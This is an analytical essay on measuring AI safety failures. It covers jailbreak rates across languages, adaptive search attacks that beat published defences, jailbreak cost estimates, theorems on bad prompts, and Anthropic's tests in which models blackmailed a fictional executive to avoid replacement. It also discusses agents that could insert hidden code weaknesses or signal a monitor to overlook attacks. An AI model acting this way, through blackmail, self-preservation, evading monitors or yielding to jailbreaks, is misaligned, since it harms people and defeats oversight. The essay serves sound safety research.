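| **GPT-4, question alone** | 0.95% | 5.08% | 12.70% | 11.43% |
| **GPT-4, with jailbreak** | 28.25% | 46.67% | 38.41% | 52.38% |

Without the jailbreak, ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe answers in English and 57 in Thai, about 29 times as many. With it, the rate was only 1.14 times as high in Thai as in English. The jailbreak already worked on most English questions, so changing the language could add few unsafe answers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision. When people simply asked the question, Javanese was more than 13 times as likely as English to produce an unsafe answer, but someone who tested ChatGPT only with the jailbreak would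 have concluded that language hardly mattered and that Javanese was slightly safer than English.

The 29-fold figure is imprecise because it rests on only two unsafe answers in English. The comparison also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In percentage points, ChatGPT's gap between English and Thai shrank from 17 to 10 under attack, while GPT-4's grew from 4 to 18. An attack hides the effect of language most when it nearly always succeeds, whatever the language.

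Jailbreaks can also reverse the apparent effect of language on safety. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on dangerous requests in English and Korean, most of them wrapped in some form of jailbreak. On average, answers to the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale of harmfulness. Without the jailbreaks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean had come from the jailbreaks working less well in that language.

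If thin training coverage causes these failures, as Deng and colleagues propose, a little safety training in the poorly covered languages should help a lot. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples across ten languages, 30% of which concerned unsafe requests. Unsafe answers to the plain questions fell from 10.19% to 3.95% on average across the nine non-English languages. With the jailbreak, they fell from 80.92% to 60.00%, a much smaller proportional drop. In further tests, larger shares of safety examples made the model safer but less useful.

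Developers seem to have closed much of the language gap since then. Lee and colleagues repeated Deng's test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was almost zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it was 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The response total works out to two per question for each model and language, so Lee and colleagues may have combined Deng's two conditions. If so, the jailbreak may obscure part of the remaining gap.

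In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that translation alone now rarely elicits harmful answers. They put 47 of Deng's questions to seven commercial models in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They compare their results with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for Swahili, but Deng measured that rate with the jailbreak. Without it, the rate was 7.94%, so these tests show much less progress than the comparison suggests.

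A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that some models were less safe in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in all three. Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba, but only because it understood little of the language. This kind of safety may disappear when the model's Yoruba improves.

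Measurement is also weak in these languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a 24% rate of unsafe responses for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of Yoruba requests. The figure comes from six responses that a program labelled unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

### Borderline cases

Deng's "unintentional" condition is only partly innocent. Most of the questions came from a collection people wrote to try to make a model misbehave, and the rest came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. Deng and colleagues then selected for harmful content. The questions were therefore products of a search, although nobody picked Thai for its ability to make ChatGPT fail on them.

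The comparison between languages is still good evidence about natural shift, because only the language changes and the questions stay the same. The rates don't estimate what Thai speakers experience, however. Deng and colleagues write that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content by accident, but their data support this only for people who ask questions like these. Some of those people would be sincere. For example, a person in distress might well ask how to self-harm without others noticing, which is one of the questions.

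In the same data, searching across languages raises the unsafe rate even though the model's answers are the same. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4's unsafe rate averaged 5.96% across the nine languages. The rate rises to 27.30% if each question is scored by its worst answer in any language, which is what an attacker could get by trying them all.

A clearer case of innocent failure comes from Hausa, a West African language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Inuwa-Dutse in which the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. They also note that many Africans routinely mix languages in conversation. Attackers mix languages too, to get around safety training, so a model can receive the same kind of text from an attacker and from someone writing normally.

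Persistent users are harder to classify. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied how models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request without any jailbreak technique. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and another model, trained to detect unsafe content, judged every response.

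At first, the models responded safely 85% to 100% of the time. This fell to between 38% and 61% by their sixth response, and to between 15% and 44% by their 51st.

As the conversation went on, the judge rated more of the user's messages safe, while the model's responses kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. If they are right, harmfulness would be what Ward and colleagues call "reflective" in their study of character traits. But a user can still pursue the original goal through a mild follow-up, such as a request for more detail, and the experiment can't separate the effects of conversation length, repetition and earlier answers.

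Salmani and Lewis call the simulated user adversarial, which is right under the definition of natural shift because the user had instructions to keep seeking something the model should refuse. But the researchers fixed a procedure and recorded what happened, rather than searching for the most effective conversation, so their results come from a sample of hostile contexts. The sample includes only two requests and can't show how common such failures are.

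The medical request also shows that the text of a conversation isn't enough to tell whether a failure is natural or adversarial. A frightened patient who asks for a dosage fifty times might produce nearly the same conversation as someone testing the model's limits. The patient's case would be a natural failure, because they want medical help and aren't trying to defeat a safeguard. The difference may not matter much to a developer deciding how to respond, since both users receive the same dangerous advice.

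### What a clean sample shows

Testers often find no failures in an unusual context, and it is tempting to conclude that there are none. A clean sample can only place a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 trials, the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If Williams and colleagues had found no failures of some type in their 1.3 million conversations, the bound would have been about 2.3 per million. To learn about much rarer failures, testers need methods that don't rely on waiting for one to occur.

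The trials must be independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of 15 turns each and finds no failures. Treating the 1,500 responses as separate trials would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, but responses in the same conversation influence one another. It is safer to treat each conversation as one trial, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of conversations that contain a failure.

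The bound also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure. If the judge misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Missed failures are a serious concern in languages for which nobody has checked the judge's accuracy.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is in a language in which the model fails 18% of the time, and the model never fails in any other language. The overall failure rate is 0.018%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about ten in that language, and the tester would have roughly a one in six chance of seeing no failures. A tester who saw none would correctly report an overall bound of 0.03%, but the failure rate for speakers of that language would be 600 times as high. To rule out a rate above 1% for them, the tester would need about 300 conversations in their language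 without a failure.

Testers can sample more from rare contexts, but only those they think of. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the behaviour, which emerged when staff used the model under monitoring. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

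## Failures found by optimized search

Someone can search for a model failure by trial and error instead of waiting for one to occur. They propose contexts, score the model's responses, keep the contexts that came closest to producing the failure, and use those to propose the next batch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) find in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most attacks that adapt to their target follow this loop, whether a person or a program runs it.

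### Forms of the search loop

Human red teamers try to break a model, often drawing on what has worked before. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 of them for an online competition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses attacks from similar competitions and reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

A second language model can also write the attacks and revise them based on how they scored. In some versions, reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights as well, so that its attacks improve with training.

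Repeated sampling is a cruder method. The attacker keeps submitting the same request, sometimes with small random changes to the spelling, until a bad response appears.

Gradient-guided optimization usually requires access to the target's weights. The gradient measures how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability of the output the attacker wants. Text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by small amounts, so the attacker uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token string.

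Gradient methods that needed little compute broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people could. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that gradient methods were still unreliable and that expert humans routinely beat automated attacks. Automated search has since improved, as AISI's technique for breaking the best-defended systems shows.

Attacks succeed much more often when the search adapts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence marks the trusted parts of the context, and another repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while an adaptive search succeeded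 more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that attackers can beat these defences but not how much effort it takes.

A search can also produce false successes, because it exploits the judge's scoring mistakes as readily as the model's failures. If an automated judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, it will report about ten successes in 10,000 tries against a model that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. Their false alarms especially raised the reported success of repeated sampling, which used up to 10,000 tries per request.

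That audit probably makes the judges look worse than they are. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI checked their own judge against 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. A judge like theirs is more likely to undercount failures than to overcount them.

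### How search differs from sampling

Repeated sampling can find a failure without changing its elicitation probability. If that probability is 0.001, a user who asks once has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 3,000 tries, it is about 95%.

Other forms of search change the context, which can raise the elicitation probability itself. Bits are one way to measure how much selection this involves. One bit picks between two equally likely options, so singling out something with probability *q* takes log₂(1/q) bits.

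| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Singling out a kind of context with probability one in a million | 20 |
| Singling out the rarest kind of context that a trillion conversations would be expected to include once | 40 |
| Choosing 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 312 |

The last figure is 20 × log₂ 50,000, or 20 × 15.6. Twenty tokens can form about 10⁹⁴ different strings, and a trillion conversations could include only a tiny fraction of them. An attacker who chooses the tokens can therefore reach contexts that ordinary use never will.

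Feedback can make 256,000 queries enough to search so many strings, whereas that many random guesses would supply only 18 bits of selection. Someone opening a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each may need 10²⁰ tries if they learn only whether the lock has opened, but 200 tries are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. Similarly, choosing the best of 512 candidates at each step supplies up to 9 bits, so 500 steps supply up to 4,500, more than enough to fix all 20 tokens. An attacker who sees only the model's final text gets less feedback than one who also sees its output probabilities or its weights.

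Users can trigger a failure even if the exact context in which it was found is improbable. Almost every long message is unique, and the chance that a user would type precisely those words is far below one in a trillion. How often users trigger the failure depends on the combined probability of all the contexts that produce it. If a model gave dangerous advice whenever someone mentioned a certain common drug, each of those conversations would be improbable on its own, but some of them would happen every day.

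The 312 bits are also the amount available to an attacker, and a failure may need far fewer. Of Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one took only about 4 bits of selection for Grok and about 6 for Gemini. So many of the 500 expert-guided combinations worked that finding one took about 0.4 bits for Grok and 1.1 for Gemini. The expert had already done most of the selecting by drawing on experience. Some selection was also built into the toolkit, since most of its building blocks came from jailbreaks that were circulating in papers, code repositories and forums. Someone starting from ordinary conversations would need many more bits to arrive at the same jailbreaks.

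### Whether every model has a bad input

In one sense, almost any language model can produce almost any output. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A researcher with access to the model can skip this step and feed in any list of numbers, including one that matches no token. In earlier experiments, researchers could dictate about 124 tokens of output by choosing the numbers at a single input position, with a 50% success rate.

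This is less surprising given that a list of 2,500 16-bit numbers can hold 40,000 bits, while 124 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 amount to about 1,900 bits. Someone who can only choose a token for that position controls about 16 bits.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove more generally that GPT-style transformers, a standard design for language models, are almost always surjective. A network is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. The exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible settings of the weights, so training is very unlikely to produce one.

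The argument is easiest to see for a single building block, which adds its input *x* to some continuous function *f* of a normalized copy of that input:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Normalization keeps LN(x) within a fixed range however large *x* is, so f(LN(x)) stays within some distance *M* of zero. To produce a chosen output *y*, we need an input that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is always within *M* of *y*, so it maps the ball of radius *M* around *y* into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the input we need. A stack of these blocks can also produce any chosen output, because we can work backwards from the last block to the first.

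The theorem concerns lists of real numbers, so the required input may not correspond to any text. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that an input can exist but take too much computation to find. Still, the result means that a test allowing arbitrary embeddings would find a bad input for practically every model of this design, however well trained, so the test couldn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

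### What Wolf and colleagues prove about prompts

With ordinary text, a model that samples its responses gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the mere possibility of a bad output is usually trivial. The more useful question is how far a prompt can raise the probability of a bad output. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) answer it under certain assumptions in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*.

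They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a given behaviour, such as politeness. They then describe the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved component and P₊ is the well-behaved one. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt, and it can be tiny but not zero.

The theorem needs two more assumptions. The bad component must have an average score of γ or lower after every possible prompt, where γ is a negative number. The components must also remain distinguishable. However long a text generated from P₋ already is, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the next sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be greater than β on average.

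Under these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. The odds of the bad component start at α to 1 − α. A prompt *s* multiplies these odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s), and each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies them by roughly e^β or more. After about ln(1/α)/β sentences, the two components have equal weight, and a few sentences later the model behaves almost entirely like the bad one.

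Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences, so five are enough. The prompt has to supply about 26 bits of selection to give the components equal weight, and each sentence supplies about 7.

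The theorem guarantees only that some prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its bad component. The abstract describes the result as applying to "any behavior that has a finite probability", which is easy to misread as saying that some prompt can make any such behaviour almost certain. Suppose a harmful sentence scores −1 and a harmless one +1. If the bad component writes harmful sentences 60% of the time, its average score is −0.2. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that makes the model write harmful sentences nearly 60% of the time, but not one that raises the rate to 99%.

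A model can also be capable of a behaviour without having a component that favours it. If a model fails at random in 1% of its responses, whatever the context, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the model has no component that behaves badly on average and can be recognised from the text.

It is uncertain whether real models meet the assumptions, since nobody knows how to extract the components from a trained network. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 to behave badly and used them as stand-ins for P₋. When they gave text from a stand-in to the ordinary chat model, the chat model began to behave badly within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long answer or a plan.

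Further theorems in the same paper, most of which need stronger assumptions, show how much some safeguards help. If the developer starts the context with instructions to behave well, the prompt that the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them. Generating *n* responses and showing only the best one helps much less, adding ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. With 100 responses and β = 5, that is about one extra sentence.

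In the Llama 2 experiments, β was about five times as large after safety training as before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Plausible inputs, paraphrase and transfer

A search among plausible inputs is more informative than an unlimited one. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) limited inputs by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens are as surprising, on average, as random draws from 100 equally likely options. They calculated perplexity from how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. Their filter rejects any prompt containing a stretch of eight tokens with a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold they chose so that 99.9%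 of natural text would pass.

Boreiko and colleagues tested attacks on ten open-weight models that are now old. The most successful attack replaces tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. Without the filter, it worked 89% of the time on average. The filter stopped the original version, but after they adapted the attack to avoid the surprising stretches of text that the filter detects, it worked 82% of the time.

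This limit is very lenient. A perplexity of 38,276 corresponds to 15.2 bits per token, almost as much as the 15.6 bits of a uniformly random choice from 50,000 tokens. The limit has to be high because code, names and typing errors make some ordinary text surprising. A jailbreak that passes the filter may still be something no user would write. Restricting the search to messages that resemble those of real users would give better evidence about ordinary use.

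Testing whether a failure survives paraphrase also helps. If changing one word makes the failure disappear, the search may have found a single odd string. If the failure survives rewording, many contexts produce it, and together they are more probable than any one alone. Suppose each token in a 20-token string has ten versions that work equally well. Then 10²⁰ strings produce the failure, and the selection required falls from 312 bits to 246. Such a failure is still far too improbable to expect in ordinary use, so a tester should express the same idea in entirely different sentences as well as swapping in synonyms.

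An attack optimized against one model may exploit a quirk of that model's weights, but if it also works on a model the attacker never queried, the two models probably share a weakness, such as a gap in their safety training. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms. Some techniques raised success rates against both Grok and Gemini across the domains they tested, while others helped only in some cases.

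### What success costs

To measure how much search it takes to find a failure, Boreiko and colleagues count computing operations, while Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in dollars. When the attacker guesses without feedback, each additional bit of selection doubles the expected number of guesses.

In their July 2026 comparison of four frontier models, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries random combinations from their toolkit. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than half, and tests the remaining combinations on about 100 requests. The expected cost is roughly the price of a query, times the number of queries per combination, times the number of combinations tried before finding a universal one. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because a random search is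 less likely to find any of ten versions of one idea than any of ten separate ideas.

| | Average cost, all domains together | Estimated cost in each domain except biology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | $58 | $102 to $206 | None found |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | $278 | $307 to $581 | None found |
| **Claude Fable 5** | None found | None found | None found |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None found | None found | None found |

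FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), summarizes this as two models that withstood attack and two that were jailbroken for under $300 each. The $300 figure is right if the attacker will accept a jailbreak in any domain, but an attacker targeting a particular domain would need to spend somewhat more on Gemini. The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

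Even the biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. If a jailbreak worked on every biology request and the judge missed a third of those successes, its recorded success rate would be 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge's misses probably vary between attacks, since expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3. But the misses could have kept some jailbreaks in the newer tests from being counted as universal.

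Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find, if one exists. They use the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for a clean sample. The estimate is the same for every such model and domain, including Grok in biology, so it reflects the size of the test and can't be used to rank the successful defences. All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

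How serious a jailbreak is depends only partly on the effort it takes. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. These grades measure how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker, so a jailbreak could score highly on all of them even if no ordinary user would ever trigger the failure.

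### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one in an unsafe model. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness. If the search would find the weakness 90% of the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 47%. A larger search budget therefore strengthens the evidence only if it makes the search more likely to find the weakness.

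FAR.AI's toolkit failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but broke two other frontier models, so the attacks could work. Jailbreaks missed by the judge are also unlikely to explain the result, because people who reviewed 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier Claude and GPT models confirmed no jailbreaks. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist fixed combinations of common techniques. It is much weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker who adapts to the target, because Nasr and colleagues broke many defences that had held against fixed attacks.

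A model with no known universal jailbreak can still fail occasionally. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 attempts on Astra would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts differ in strength, so the chance would be higher for an attacker who knows which attempts tend to work and lower for one who keeps repeating a weak attempt.

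## What a searched-for failure shows about the model

A jailbreak found by search shows that the model can fail in that way. Some AI safety researchers also see it as a sign that training never gave the model the values its developer intended, in which case the model might also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Whether this follows depends on how the jailbreak works and how much searching it took to find.

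### The argument from jailbreaks to misalignment

The argument starts from unambiguous requests, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe or for help breaking into a hospital's computers. Granting them would break the simple rule against helping people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. This rule appears throughout human writing, so a model encounters it constantly while learning to predict text, and developers then reinforce it heavily. If models reliably learned any human value, they should have learned this one.

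Models also seem to understand the rule. A chatbot can explain why it would be wrong to help someone make a nerve agent. When requests are in low-resource languages, models' internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, even when the models answer the harmful ones.

Yet an attacker can get past the refusals with superficial changes, such as putting the request in another language, in the past tense or in the format of a data file. Someone who understood the rule wouldn't be fooled, because rewording the request doesn't make a nerve agent less deadly. According to this argument, the model learned a proxy for the rule, a pattern that matched it throughout training but doesn't match it elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It is one form of inner misalignment, in which a model ends up pursuing something other than what its developer trained it to pursue.

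The argument is against the optimistic view that capable models learn human values from text almost automatically. But the evidence that jailbreaks take little effort has weakened. Translating a request is now rarely enough to jailbreak a model, and Timm and colleagues' toolkit failed against two frontier models. The years of patching needed to teach models a rule suggest that alignment is difficult, but they don't show that the newest models still follow a proxy.

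In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière thinks that models lack something more basic, the ability to weigh one norm against another. An assistant's norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict, and he argues that most jailbreaks exploit such conflicts, for example by making a refusal look unhelpful. Con artists put people under similar pressure, but people can override their first reaction by deliberating about which norm matters more in the situation. Millière thinks this makes them harder to manipulate.

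In the usual training methods, human raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the assistant to score well with the second model. Millière thinks this teaches the assistant to respond safely to particular kinds of prompt but doesn't give it a general way to resolve conflicts. He adds that models trained to reason before answering still have this problem and may have new weaknesses.

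His diagnosis could be tested by comparing two kinds of training. If training on good responses produces only shallow dispositions, more of it should help little in unfamiliar situations, while training that conveys the reasons for those responses might help more.

### Would a well-meaning model fail too?

A pharmacist who fills a convincing forged prescription has made a mistake, but that doesn't show she wants to supply addicts. In some jailbreaks, the attacker similarly invents circumstances in which helping would be right, and the model can't check them. The model may then break a rule without knowing it.

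Jailbreaks that rely on a moral excuse may be weak evidence that a model has good values, since the excuse should have no effect on a model that gives moral considerations no weight. But the model could also comply because it is merely continuing a pattern from its training text, in which people often help after hearing a good excuse.

We can check whether deception explains a failure by asking whether the model's action would be right if everything the attacker told it were true. Many attacks involve no false story. Translating a question into Thai tells the model nothing false, yet it made ChatGPT much less safe in Deng and colleagues' tests. Repeated sampling asks the same question again, and Salmani and Lewis's simulated user relied on persistence.

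Some attacks work without deceiving the model, so deception can't be the general explanation. But these failures aren't always evidence of bad values. A model that fails on a request in Thai may understand Thai poorly, and one that fails once in a thousand identical requests may make occasional mistakes, as careful people do.

Another reply is that a different character was answering, so the assistant itself didn't misbehave. On this view, training could have failed to give the assistant good values, or it could have failed to ensure that the network keeps playing the assistant. A jailbreak that works by changing the persona is strong evidence of the second failure and only weak evidence of the first. The harm to a victim is the same either way, but the distinction affects how to fix the problem. The reply doesn't cover every case, since some jailbreaks still worked when Lu and colleagues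 held models near the assistant persona.

A third objection is that an attacker with enough optimization can get almost any output from almost any model, so a successful attack doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has bad values. If an enormous search would succeed against 99% of models with bad values and 95% of models with good ones, a success raises that chance only to 51%. If a quick search would succeed against 60% of the bad models and 10% of the good ones, a success raises the chance to 86%.

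The objection is therefore weak against jailbreaks that take little search to find, the kind the misalignment argument relies on. It does mean that anyone who cites a jailbreak as evidence of bad values should also report how much search it took, including the work that went into the attacker's tools.

### Misbehaving "of its own accord"

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, consider an agent that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related one where it would behave badly. For example, a coding agent might write sound code today but insert a hidden weakness under other conditions. They want a method that takes the innocent context and finds the bad one. Such a method could reveal a signal that would make an AI monitor deliberately overlook an attack.

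A tester can easily check a candidate context by running the model on it and reading the output, but finding one is hard because the model may be behaving well so that it can misbehave later. Irving, Bloom and Korbak expect a solution to need access to the model's internals, and they report that no approach works yet. Bloom has since helped create *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that change a context to bring out a particular behaviour.

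They also recognize that jailbreaks complicate the goal, because a model vulnerable to jailbreaks has bad contexts even if it isn't scheming or hiding anything. They believe there is a sensible notion of bad contexts that excludes jailbreaks, but that defining it is subtle.

A commenter on the post raised the objection about optimization and suggested looking at sequences of outputs. The commenter was less worried about a single bad output than about a model that keeps responding badly as the conversation continues and the context changes, as an agent carrying out a takeover plan would.

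Irving, the chief scientist at AISI, answered that this was probably only part of the definition. A strong jailbreak could push even a model with no harmful intent into a lasting red region, so the definition also needed a condition on inputs. He thought it meaningful to say that an AI is unlikely to end up there "of its own accord, under nonadversarial distributions of inputs", and asked whether anyone had seen a good definition along these lines. Other commenters suggested searching only plausible text, or only scenarios that the model would believe and reason about as if they were real.

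In another comment, Irving says that a jailbreak found by searching through paraphrases is a real jailbreak, but may not be much evidence of "intentional misalignment".

His proposal doesn't specify which inputs are nonadversarial. Real traffic includes attackers, and an agent working for an innocent user can come across a web page with planted instructions. Agents also create much of their own context by choosing which files to open and what notes to keep, so an agent could reach a bad context that no user would have written.

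It is also unclear how unlikely the bad behaviour must be to meet Irving's condition. An agent that waits for a rare chance to do great damage would almost never misbehave on ordinary inputs, so it could meet the condition and still be the kind of agent the post was written to catch.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in scenarios where the user had no bad intent but researchers had searched for circumstances that would lead the model to misbehave. In one, a model managed a fictional company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. In the main version, the model was also told to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement model had different priorities. Nobody asked the model to threaten anyone.

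Anthropic ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic had repeatedly revised its prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and had closed off honest alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that the executive's likely successors shared his views.

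Other versions removed parts of the situation. In one, the replacement model had the same goals as the current one:

| Runs with blackmail | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 96% | 86% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 95% | 78% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | About 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 65% | 1% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, no model attempted blackmail. Comparing versions of the test in this way is more informative than the blackmail rates alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both blackmailed the executive in most runs of the main version, but GPT-4.1 did so only when it had a goal to defend, while the threat of replacement was usually enough for Opus 4. A low rate can also depend on details of the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail in the main version, but a small addition raised its rate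 to 12%.

The company was fictional, so the model was acting on false information. That doesn't excuse this behaviour, because blackmail would have been wrong even if every email had been real.

The dispute is over what the tests show about propensity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

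Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, believe studies of AI scheming also rely too much on anecdotes and need better control conditions and clearer theories. They distinguish capability from propensity, since a model may know how to do something without tending to do it. The blackmail tests are open to this criticism because the researchers kept changing the situation until the model did what they were looking for. But unlike the early ape research, the tests included control conditions.

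Defenders reply that the tests were meant as an existence proof. Safety training should prevent blackmail even in a contrived situation, so a single reproducible case shows that the training failed. The failure also differs from a typical jailbreak, in which someone asks for the harmful behaviour. Anthropic itself knew of no such behaviour in real use, and it wrote that the research "in no way suggested" that models have a penchant for spontaneous blackmail.

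This defends the existence claim well, but it leaves open which disposition the tests revealed. That disposition may be a drive for self-preservation or a tendency to continue a dramatic story in the expected way. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next* takes something like the second view, arguing that it is very difficult to make models dishonest or evil by prompting alone, and that the known examples make it fairly clear to the model that it should lie. Anthropic similarly acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged models to connect them.

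A model that is only continuing a story can still send a real email, but it would be dangerous in different situations from a model that is trying to preserve itself. The story-continuing model would be dangerous when its context resembled a thriller, whereas the self-preserving model would be dangerous whenever someone planned to replace it, even in ordinary circumstances.

### Why Claude blackmailed, and what changed

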